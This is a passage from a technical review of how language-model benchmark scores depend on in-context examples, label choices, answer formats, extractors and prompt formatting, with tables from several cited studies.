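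The results varied by task. When the model chose the better of two chatbot responses, one example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. In another task, the 8-billion-parameter model judged whether proposed solutions to the school word problems in GSM8K were right. Random labels raised its accuracy to about 61%, roughly 10 points above its zero-shot score, which must therefore have been close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sixteen examples with correct labels raised it to about 68%. On a fourth dataset, where the model guessed whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, it did significantly worse with randomly labeled examples than with none.

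Shrivastava and colleagues also filled the prompts with the model's own predicted labels. They used its zero-shot predictions as examples, put the resulting predictions in the next prompt, and corrected predictions that contradicted one another. This recovered 83–100% of the gap. On one of the datasets, questions about common misconceptions, the rule for spotting contradictions used the correct labels and so leaked some information. On the other two, the model got nearly all the benefit of few-shot prompting without seeing any outside labels. This is strong evidence that examples point the model to a skill it already has rather than teach it a new one, at least when the task is to judge an answer that someone else has written.

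### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels give the model a consistent mapping to learn, and that mapping contradicts what it learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labeled "negative", but scored the model's answers against the correct labels. With two possible labels, a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, while one that follows them perfectly scores far below 50%.

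When the labels in the examples were flipped, small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM, a base model with up to 540 billion parameters, fell to as little as 31%, so it was following the flipped examples more often than not. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had already been instruction-tuned, dropped the most, from 90.3% to 22.5%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), which tested models including the open models LLaMA and Falcon, also found that flipping labels usually lowers scores significantly.

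Incorrect examples can make an incorrect answer the plausible continuation, and a large base model may then fail at a task it can do well. Instruction tuning seems to weaken this effect. The tuned version of PaLM did not fall below chance even with every label flipped, so errors in a few-shot prompt may lower a base model's score more than its tuned version's.

Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove the conflict, but the model still has to learn which label goes with which class. Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and arbitrary labels (mostly numbers) on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of various sizes. Scores with random labels stayed roughly level as model size and the number of examples increased, and even the smallest GPT-3 model tested, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Scores with arbitrary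 labels started low and rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones.

This pattern helps reconcile the studies. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters, a range in which recognition dominates. Larger models also use the pairing of inputs with labels. Wei and colleagues found the same for some harder tasks: with arbitrary labels on RTE, PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion.

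However, a model that learns that "foo" means positive has learned only a new name for a familiar distinction. Its ability to tell a favourable review from a hostile one comes from pretraining. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be mapping the examples back to concepts they already have, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, the models' scores with arbitrary labels rose much less with model size.

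The balance can also shift within a single training run. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both abilities through pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition correlates with worse few-shot performance. A few-shot score may therefore change between two checkpoints partly because the model uses its examples differently.

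### What the score then measures

A few-shot score is a lower bound on the skill a model already had if the examples only point to the task. If they teach the task, the score applies only to a model that gets the same help, as with the French–English dictionary in the previous section. GPT-3 scored 67.2% on removing symbols from words with a prompt full of solved examples but only 8.3% without them, so it is uncertain how much of that skill it had beforehand.

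Testing the model with random labels is a cautious way to separate the two. Random pairs contain no information about the mapping, so the model's score with them must come from elsewhere, mostly from pretraining. In Shrivastava and colleagues' solution-judging task, 61% is therefore a lower bound on the skill the model already had. The other 7 points could come from learning from the prompt. They could also come from recognition, because random labels mislead a model that pays attention to them, and correct labels remove that interference.

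The distinction matters less for assessing misuse. A user who has good examples can paste them into the prompt, and a skill the model learns from them is as useful as one it already had. But fewer people could obtain a skill that the prompt has to teach. Anyone can write a prompt that points to a familiar task, but only someone who already has solved cases of a difficult procedure can write a prompt that teaches it.

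### Worked reasoning in examples

Nearly all the label experiments use classification, where an experimenter can swap one label for another and leave the rest of the prompt intact. This is harder in mathematics, where the examples usually contain a worked solution as well as an answer. Prompting with such examples is commonly called chain-of-thought prompting and is described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). For the bakery problem, a model that imitates them might write "7 trays of 12 rolls make 84 rolls. 84 − 30 = 54." The model writes 84 first instead of having to produce 54 straight after the question, and the probability of everything that follows then depends on 84.

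There is some evidence that worked solutions mostly draw out skills the model already has, rather than teach it new ones. According to the textbook, large models can often reason with decent accuracy when the prompt has no examples and only adds "Let's think step by step", a phrase that contains no mathematics. Min and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who altered the reasoning in the examples. Pairing a question with the solution to a different question lowered scores significantly, but wrong equations did less harm than one might expect. So the solution apparently has to be relevant to its question, but its arithmetic can be wrong.

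What an in-context example does depends on what its solution contains. A worked school problem shows a model how to lay out steps it has probably seen thousands of times. An example that works through an obscure clinical formula also gives the model the formula, so a higher score on other patients with the same condition at least partly reflects what the model learned from the prompt.

### More examples

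If examples only identify the task, a handful should be enough. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. A score that keeps rising with dozens or hundreds of examples suggests that the model is learning something from them. This fits the results of Pan and colleagues, who found that performance with arbitrary labels improved as examples were added.

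GPT-3's context window was too short to test this with many more examples. Later models accept much longer prompts, and in 2024 Agarwal and colleagues popularised *many-shot* prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of examples. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* that Agarwal and colleagues found accuracy often improves as examples are added, especially on tasks with a fixed structure.

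Upasani and colleagues then looked for the point where more examples stop helping. In one of their tests, Banking77, a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose steadily until the prompt held about 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total, and then levelled off. A 70-billion-parameter model did better with fewer examples, but its accuracy dropped at the largest prompt size. The boundaries between the categories are partly a convention of the dataset, so it makes sense that examples keep adding information for so long.

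Performance on other tasks levelled off much sooner. Accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, improved sharply with a few examples and then levelled off. Translation improved only a little throughout. With worked reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, rose up to four examples, then flattened and declined. Upasani and colleagues suggest that long solutions compete for the model's attention. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) finds that models learn well from a few examples but not from many, and also attributes this to difficulty with long contexts.

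These limits may not apply to base models. Upasani and colleagues used instruction-tuned models for their main experiments and report that the base models they tried performed poorly even with very long prompts. The tuned models learned from the same prompts, so a base model's poor many-shot score is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

### When examples lower the score

Even correct examples in a prompt can lower a model's score, though few-shot prompting is often assumed to be the stronger setting. GPT-3 scored 72.5% on LAMBADA with one example and 76.2% with none. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model needed several examples to recognise the unusual fill-in-the-blank format.

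Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) give more recent cases in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They asked eight base models to reason step by step, with and without worked examples. The tests were GSM8K, this time with the models solving the problems themselves, and MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. The scores are pass@20, the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer in 20 attempts.

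| Base model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, few-shot | Change | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, few-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 56.71 | 73.92 | +17.21 | 62.08 | 46.42 | −15.66 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50 | 93.25 | +6.75 | 61.89 | 44.79 | −17.10 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 95.37 | +4.55 | 51.67 | 61.60 | +9.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 97.12 | +0.53 | 62.99 | 78.99 | +16.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 97.88 | −0.98 | 76.22 | 89.40 | +13.18 |
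| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 96.21 | −1.51 | 70.11 | 79.08 | +8.97 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 83.25 | −3.25 | 42.69 | 52.05 | +9.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 92.95 | −4.70 | 52.05 | 72.40 | +20.35 |

On GSM8K, the examples raised the scores of four models and lowered those of four others. Llama-3B gained 17 points, while Qwen3-8B lost almost 5. All three Qwen models declined, which may be due to their training. Perhaps their pretraining data already included many problems with solutions in a distinct style. Munjal and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of examples on base models to strong zero-shot performance. This fits the models that already score near the maximum and have little room to improve, but it does not explain why some models got worse.

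The way Munjal and colleagues drew answers from the base models may also have contributed. They started each answer from a different likely first token and then always took the most probable next token, rather than sampling 20 independent solutions. Pass@20 benefits from variety among the attempts, and in-context examples could reduce that variety by pushing all the attempts toward the same style of solution. A model might then become more accurate on a typical attempt and still score lower on pass@20, but these figures are not enough to test this.

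Gains on MedCalc are larger, at 9 to 20 points for six of the eight models. Some of the gain may come from models learning formulas from the examples that they did not already know. The declines for the other two models are doubtful. In the more detailed results, the zero-shot scores of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B are identical in six of the seven calculation categories and differ by less than a point in the other. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

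An evaluator who wants the highest lower bound should therefore test each model with and without examples and keep the better setting, making that choice on questions separate from those used for the final score. For GSM8K in this table, that means the few-shot prompt for Llama-3B and the zero-shot prompt for Qwen3-8B. Using the same setting for both would look fairer but would understate one model's skill.

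## How answer format hides or reveals skill

Few-shot examples also show a model where a question ends, what an answer looks like and where it goes. An evaluator can convey much of this without examples through format priming, which means laying out the prompt so that the most likely continuation is an answer in a usable form. A poor layout can lower a capable model's score to chance, and a better one can restore it without changing the model or the question.

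### From question to mark

The answer to the earlier bakery problem is 54. Whether a correct answer counts depends on several choices unrelated to arithmetic.

The evaluator chooses a document frame, the surrounding text that makes one kind of document more likely than another. Under the heading "Worked solutions", the model is more likely to write a solution than another question. The prompt ends with an answer cue such as "Answer:". If the cue is "Solution:" instead, the model will probably write some working before the answer.

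Many evaluators also wrap the question in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate general instructions (the system message), the user's question and the reply. Developers tune assistants on these markers, but a base model may have seen few of them. A template can contain instructions the evaluator didn't write. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) notes that the default system message for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around its contents.

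The next choice is when to stop the output. If the program cuts it at the first line break, it loses any answer that comes after several lines of working. If it cuts too late, the model may have started a new problem, and the last number in the text then comes from that problem. Lyu let Qwen2.5-1.5B write up to 2,048 tokens per question. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the model reached the limit on 98.7% of the questions, and Lyu's extractor found an answer in only 6.7% of the outputs.

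Finally, the extractor has to find the answer. Suppose the model ends with "so 54 of the original 84 rolls remain." An extractor that takes the last number returns 84, and one that looks only for a boxed answer returns nothing. Both mark the response wrong, although a person would accept it.

### Base models as assistants

Format priming can turn a base model into a passable chat assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that untuned models given a bare request tend to repeat it, invent more questions, add background, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully. A simple template marking where the request and the reply begin and end was enough to get replies consistently, even without examples.

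Lin and colleagues' main method, URIAL, adds a system message and the same three sample exchanges to every request. They rewrote the sample answers in the style of a chat assistant. Each answer affirms the question, gives some background, lists detailed points or steps, and closes with a summary and safety caveats. Three fixed examples can supply little knowledge about most topics, so they mainly demonstrate a style.

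On 1,000 varied instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat the assistant-tuned models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. The ratings covered helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Several of these qualities depend heavily on presentation, which the sample answers demonstrate, so the result is weak evidence of skill at hard mathematics or code.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changed the model's token choices. They had the tuned Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token in its answers. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" or the "Thank" that opens a polite reply. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

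These percentages apply when the earlier part of the tuned model's answer is already in place. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would still fall outside the base model's top three, and one early token can decide whether the base model answers at all. A good opening therefore helps, and with "Thank you for asking! The" already written, the base model could fluently supply the answer.

Some Qwen2.5 base models score significantly higher with no template, a finding from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Perhaps their pretraining data contained many problems followed directly by solutions, which would make a bare problem more like the text they were trained on. But familiar text can also prompt recall, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can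 complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, so some of its gain without a template might come from memory rather than skill.

### Choosing a letter or scoring the full answer

Comparing the probabilities of answer options avoids extractors and stop conditions, but the evaluator still has to decide what to compare. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) show how much the results depend on that choice. They tested 22 base and tuned models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, using both letter scoring and full-text scoring, and corrected the full-text scores for length.

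Without examples, the 22 models averaged 63.6% on MMLU by letter and 40.1% by full text. On HellaSwag, where models choose a sensible ending for a passage, they averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by full text. The table gives results for three Llama base models with no examples and with ten. Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, 20% on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and 50% on PIQA (practical tasks around the house).

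| Test and scoring | 1B, no examples | 1B, ten | 3B, no examples | 3B, ten | 8B, no examples | 8B, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, letter | 44.3 | 32.5 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 80.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, full text | 35.5 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 43.3 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, letter | 51.7 | 28.7 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 75.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, full text | 39.2 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 69.0 | 45.9 | 72.3 |
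| HellaSwag, letter | 25.1 | 25.7 | 25.1 | 39.3 | 25.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag, full text | 62.7 | 63.4 | 72.7 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| PIQA, letter | 49.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 74.5 | 51.6 | 79.3 |
| PIQA, full text | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 82.0 |

All three models score at chance on HellaSwag when they answer by letter without examples. But one of them, with 8 billion parameters, ranks the right ending first 78.5% of the time when the program scores the endings directly. An evaluator who saw only the letter score might conclude that this model can't tell a sensible ending from an absurd one. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which trains a model to continue text. On school science questions, models do better when answering by letter, because many of the questions ask which of several things fits a description and the full-text prompt never shows the alternatives.

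Ten examples recover much of the lost accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model but almost none for the smallest. On CommonsenseQA, they lower the smallest model's score by 23 points under letter scoring and raise it by 22 points under full-text scoring. Its best result there, 61.4%, requires both full-text scoring and examples.

The choice of answer format can also distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. When answering by letter with no examples in the prompt, the base version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small scores 25.2% on HellaSwag and the tuned version scores 86.3%, so tuning seems to add 61 points. When the full answer text is used instead of letters, they score 81.0% and 80.7%. A single example in the prompt raises the base model's letter score to 74.6%. The tuned model still leads by about 12 points by letter when both have ten examples, so tuning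 may have improved something besides familiarity with lettered options.

Lee and colleagues also train a small classifier to choose the format for each question. For the smallest Llama, this raises HellaSwag from 62.7% to 71.8% and PIQA from 76.7% to 88.4%. However, the description of the classifier lists "the index of the answer" among its inputs. If that means the correct answer, the classifier could raise the score of a model that always picks the same letter by choosing letter scoring only when that letter is right. On HellaSwag, this would give full marks on a quarter of the questions and the usual 62.7% on the rest, or 72.0% overall. On PIQA, it would give 88.3%. Both figures are so close to the reported scores that the gains may come from the classifier's access to the answers rather than from the model's skill.

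### One set of outputs, several extractors

Most mathematics tests and many newer multiple-choice results depend on a program that extracts answers from generated text. Lyu asked how much of the reported benefit of RLVR comes from this program. The study used seven pairs of open models, each with a base model and a model that another team had trained directly from it by RLVR. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight tests, once with a request for a boxed answer and once without. Lyu then scored the stored outputs with extractors from six public code repositories and with Lyu's own fixed extractor.

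The fixed extractor accepts a letter only where the model clearly presents it as the answer, for example in a box, alone on a line or following the words "the answer is". If it finds no such letter, it marks the question wrong, whichever model wrote the output. Let $g_{\text{rep}}$ be the trained model's lead over its base model according to a public extractor, and $g_{\text{fix}}$ its lead on the same outputs according to the fixed one. The share of the reported gain that comes from format is then

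$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its RLVR-trained successor gave the same answer in a box. An extractor that reads only boxed answers marked the first wrong and the second right. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that extractor measured a gain of 30.6 points from training. The corrected extractor showed a gain of 9.8 points, so format accounted for 68% of the apparent gain.

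Even 9.8 points is probably an overestimate of the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs and in seven of the trained model's. The extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math repository, which also accepts letters in running text, found the correct answer in 43 of the base model's 56 and gave a gain of 1.0 point. With another extractor, which requires a line of the form "Answer: B", the result was a loss of 1.8 points. The same 1,000 outputs can therefore support anything from a small loss to a very large gain.

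Lyu's main result pools four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and ARC-Challenge. None of these benchmarks test the mathematics that RLVR had rewarded. The result includes only comparisons where the reported gain is clearly positive and the fixed extractor finds answers at similar rates in both models' outputs. Across these 46 comparisons, the average gain is 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed one. The format share is 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

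The difference arises because the base models boxed their answers less often than the trained models did. Among outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' and 58.3% of the trained models' contained a box. (These figures include two further pairs.) On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed about 96% of their answers, and the box-only extractors showed almost no false gain.

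Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the extractor itself could have produced the result. As a check, language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answer or which model had written them. Based on their readings, the format share is 77%. Requesting a box in the prompt lowers the original share only to 79%, and including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers it to 75%. The share varies more with the type of public extractor. It is 85% and 83% for the two that read only boxes, and 56% for the one that also accepts letters in the text.

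The 82% figure applies to the specific extractors and models tested. Three of the four pairs are Qwen models, which account for nearly all of the reported gain, and all four pairs come from one research group's releases. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' own repositories don't use them for, so the figure is not an estimate of how much published gains are inflated.

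The effect almost vanishes in the only larger pair with enough gains to analyse. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a different RLVR recipe, the format share is 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt requests a box, the 32-billion-parameter base model supplies one in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the base models in the four smaller pairs. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% here would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Larger base models may follow formatting requests better, but this pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and developer, and we can't tell from one pair which difference explains the result.

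### Rewarding format alone

Re-marking stored outputs can recover only answers that the model wrote down. If the answer never appears, the evaluator has to change what the model writes. One way to measure the skill hidden in these cases is to train the model with reinforcement learning that rewards any readable final answer, right or wrong. This reward carries no information about mathematics, so gains from it probably come from skill or memory that the model already had.

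Wang and colleagues tried a format reward on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 1,209 training problems. The table compares it with ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers, on the same problems. The last column gives the format reward's gain as a percentage of RLVR's gain.

| Test | Before training | Format reward | True reward | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 73.6 | 77% |
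| AMC 2023 (school competition) | 28.1 | 45.9 | 50.6 | 79% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 22.2 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 68% |
| Minerva Math (undergraduate science) | 8.1 | 17.6 | 32.4 | 39% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 22% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 15% |
| Average | 17.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 | 61% |

The format reward recovers most of the gain on MATH-500 and AMC but little on the AIME. One would expect this if the untrained model could already solve many of the easier problems, but few of the hard ones, and failed to give its answers in the required format. The AIME percentages are rough because each year's test has only 30 questions.

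Wang and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation for the jump on MATH-500, that the extractor had overlooked finished answers. They had another language model judge whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. By this measure the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as its 36.0% with the extractor, so the missing answers were not in the text. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, and Wang and colleagues suggest that many of these never reached a final result.

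Other light interventions had a similar effect. Twenty training steps that only encouraged more varied tokens, with no reward, raised the MATH-500 score to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this also worked by fixing the format. One worked example in the prompt, with a solution generated by the model itself, raised the score to 59.0% with no training. Four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code raised it to only 49.8%, and the first of those four alone lowered it to 34.6%. The 36.0% was therefore a valid but very loose lower bound, and a good prompt could have raised it by 23 points.

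The accuracy a format reward recovers varies between models and set-ups. Lyu cites a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which rewarding the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B for including a box raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 13.8 points, about half the gain from the true reward. Both studies used Qwen2.5-Math models, which are a poor basis for generalising because they are already familiar with MATH-500. In Wang and colleagues' study, the reward-free training added only 7 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been tuned.

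### The base models' side of the comparison

A low base score makes any later training look more effective. In a 2025 essay that Lyu summarises, Chandak and colleagues compared the base-model scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning with the official scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported lower scores. Chandak and colleagues named answer format and parsing among the causes and argued that part of the claimed gains comes from these low base scores. They also asked researchers to release individual outputs so that others could re-mark them.

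Published figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU fit the criticism. The paper on SimpleRL-Zoo, the release that supplied most of Lyu's model pairs, reports 38.0% before RLVR and 56.6% after. On Lyu's outputs, with a prompt that asks for a boxed answer and the fixed extractor, the same two models score 53.6% and 57.4%. The two evaluations differ by less than 1 point for the trained model but by almost 16 points for the base model. They used different questions, prompts and sampling, so the discrepancy can't be attributed to the extractor alone.

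An official score may also be an unfair baseline, because the developer may have used well-chosen examples that would help the trained model too. Both models should therefore get the same search over formats. A gain in format can still be a real improvement for users, who want complete answers in the expected place. But it is misleading to present that gain as better reasoning, or to treat the low base score as evidence that the model lacked the skill before training.

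### Unreadable answers

Suppose an extractor finds an answer in a fraction $r$ of the outputs, and a fraction $a$ of those answers are correct. Counting unread outputs as wrong gives a score of $ra$. If the extractor makes no mistakes when it does find an answer, the share of outputs that really contain a correct answer lies somewhere in the range

$$ra \;\le\; \text{share with a correct answer} \;\le\; ra + (1-r)$$

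A small pilot by Lyu with Llama-3.1-8B and its RLVR-trained successor shows how wide this range can be. On 100 questions, the fixed extractor found 80 answers from the base model, 59 of them correct, and 53 from the trained model, 40 of them correct. The trained model therefore scored 19 points lower, although accuracy among the extracted answers was about the same, 73.8% for the base model and 75.5% for the trained model. The base model may have stated anywhere from 59 to 79 correct answers and the trained model from 40 to 87, so the scores don't show which model did better.

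The upper limit of this range applies only to what the model wrote under one prompt. An output that stops before the answer counts as a failure, but the model might have finished the problem with a different prompt or a later stopping point, as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did with a single example. A format failure reduces the lower bound on the model's skill, but it isn't evidence that the skill is missing.

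The lower bound can also fail if the extractor credits answers that the model never gave. One of the public extractors in Lyu's study returns the whole response when it finds no box, and the marking program then compares the first character with the correct letter, so a response that opens with the word "Answer" counts as a choice of A. This gave credit to 7.0% of the base models' outputs and 4.6% of the trained models' outputs on the tests outside mathematics. Lyu had extended this extractor beyond its original use, which was to read only a marked answer section, but any extractor that guesses carries the same risk.

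Lyu recommends reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs, which an evaluator can measure before training. A rate as low as Qwen2.5-1.5B's 6.7% is a reason to change the prompt or the stopping rule and rerun the test before interpreting the score.

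## How far scores move with the choice of prompt

Even when an extractor reads every answer correctly, the same model can score very differently on two prompts that a person would call equivalent. Reordering the three solved problems before the bakery question, or replacing the colon after "Answer" with a space, doesn't make the arithmetic any harder. Yet researchers have measured gaps of more than 80 points, in the worst cases, between prompts that differ in these ways, although some of the gap reflects how they scored the answers.

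### The order of the examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and asked it to label others as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

An order of few-shot examples that works well for one model may work badly for another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The rank correlation of the orders' scores between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, so an order's rank on the smaller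 model barely predicted its rank on the larger one. Adding examples raised average accuracy, but accuracy still varied a lot between orders.

On some tasks, larger models' scores varied less with the choice of prompt. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on Subj, a dataset of sentences to classify as subjective or objective. Both figures are rough because cost limited the test to two sets of examples, each in 12 orders.

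Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured the most common label in the prompt, the labels nearest the end of the prompt, and words common in its pretraining text. When the prompt had three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of predictions were negative, so the last example outweighed the majority. On a balanced test with 14 topics, the model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". These biases also help explain why adding a single example can lower a score, since the model often repeats that example's label.

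In Zhao and colleagues' test of factual recall, GPT-3 gave the fourth example's answer 16.1 percentage points too often and the first example's answer 8.5 points too often. These figures suggest a stronger bias toward the later example, but *Order Matters* (2025), a comparison of ways to choose and order examples, attributes Zhao and colleagues' result to over-reliance on early examples.

### Correcting for label bias

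Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, needs no extra labelled data. The evaluator keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. The evaluator then divides the probability of each label $v$ on a real input $x$ by its probability on the empty one, and picks the label with the highest ratio:

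$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_v \frac{p(v \mid x)}{p(v \mid \text{N/A})}$$

In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive and a 38.2% chance of being negative. Suppose it then gives a real review 55% for positive and 45% for negative, so the uncorrected label is positive. The correction divides each probability by the one for "N/A", which gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the label changes to negative. For this prompt, the correction raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs. When the model had to write an answer, they corrected only the first token.

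The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made it more stable across prompts. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with two examples per prompt, accuracy was much higher but still varied widely with the order of the examples.

A model can therefore score near chance even when its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive, but counting a review as positive only when the model gave that label a probability above 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Finding that threshold required labelled reviews, which the "N/A" correction does not need. A calibrated score is a valid lower bound on the model's skill for anyone who can read its probabilities, but some commercial services show users only text.

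### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the formatting. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing the separator after a word such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalization, and the numbering of options, but not the words. They call the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layout the spread.

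Very small edits to a prompt could change accuracy a great deal. In a task that involved distinguishing four kinds of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another task, deleting the space after a double colon raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%. In a third, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised it by ten points.

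With just ten random formats per task, the median spread between the highest and lowest scores was 7.5 points across several models and numbers of examples. Chance explains part of that. If a model's true accuracy were 50% with every format, ten independent scores on 1,000 questions each would still have a spread of about 5 points, or somewhat less if all ten used the same questions. But on a fifth of the tasks, every LLaMA-2 setting had a spread of at least 15 points, which is too large to be noise.

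For a wider search, Sclar and colleagues used their algorithm, FormatSpread, on 320 formats and 53 tasks. Scoring every format on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers per task, so the algorithm treats the search as a gambler's choice among slot machines. It scores a format on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and picks the next format at random, weighted by the chance that it is the best. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 40,000 answers per task, the results were:

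| Model | Median spread | A quarter of tasks had at least | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, one example | 17.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, five examples | – | 31.0 | 84.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

LLaMA-2-70B is a base model, while GPT-3.5 had been tuned. Tuning may explain GPT-3.5's smaller spread, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Sclar and colleagues tested them differently. To save memory, they ran LLaMA in a compressed 4-bit version. They scored LLaMA by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, and GPT-3.5 by checking whether its output began with the right one.

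There is also no easy way to search for a good format. Sclar and colleagues made two successive small edits to a format and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did in 32.4% of multiple-choice cases and 33.6% of the others, almost exactly the third expected if the accuracies were in random order. An improvement from one small edit is therefore no sign that further edits in the same direction will help, so an evaluator has to sample a wide range of formats.

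Changing the prompt format can also reverse which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals.

### How much of this is scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six tests, using 12 templates per test that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the original. When they scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language model compared them with the answer key, the standard deviation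 fell to 0.5 points.

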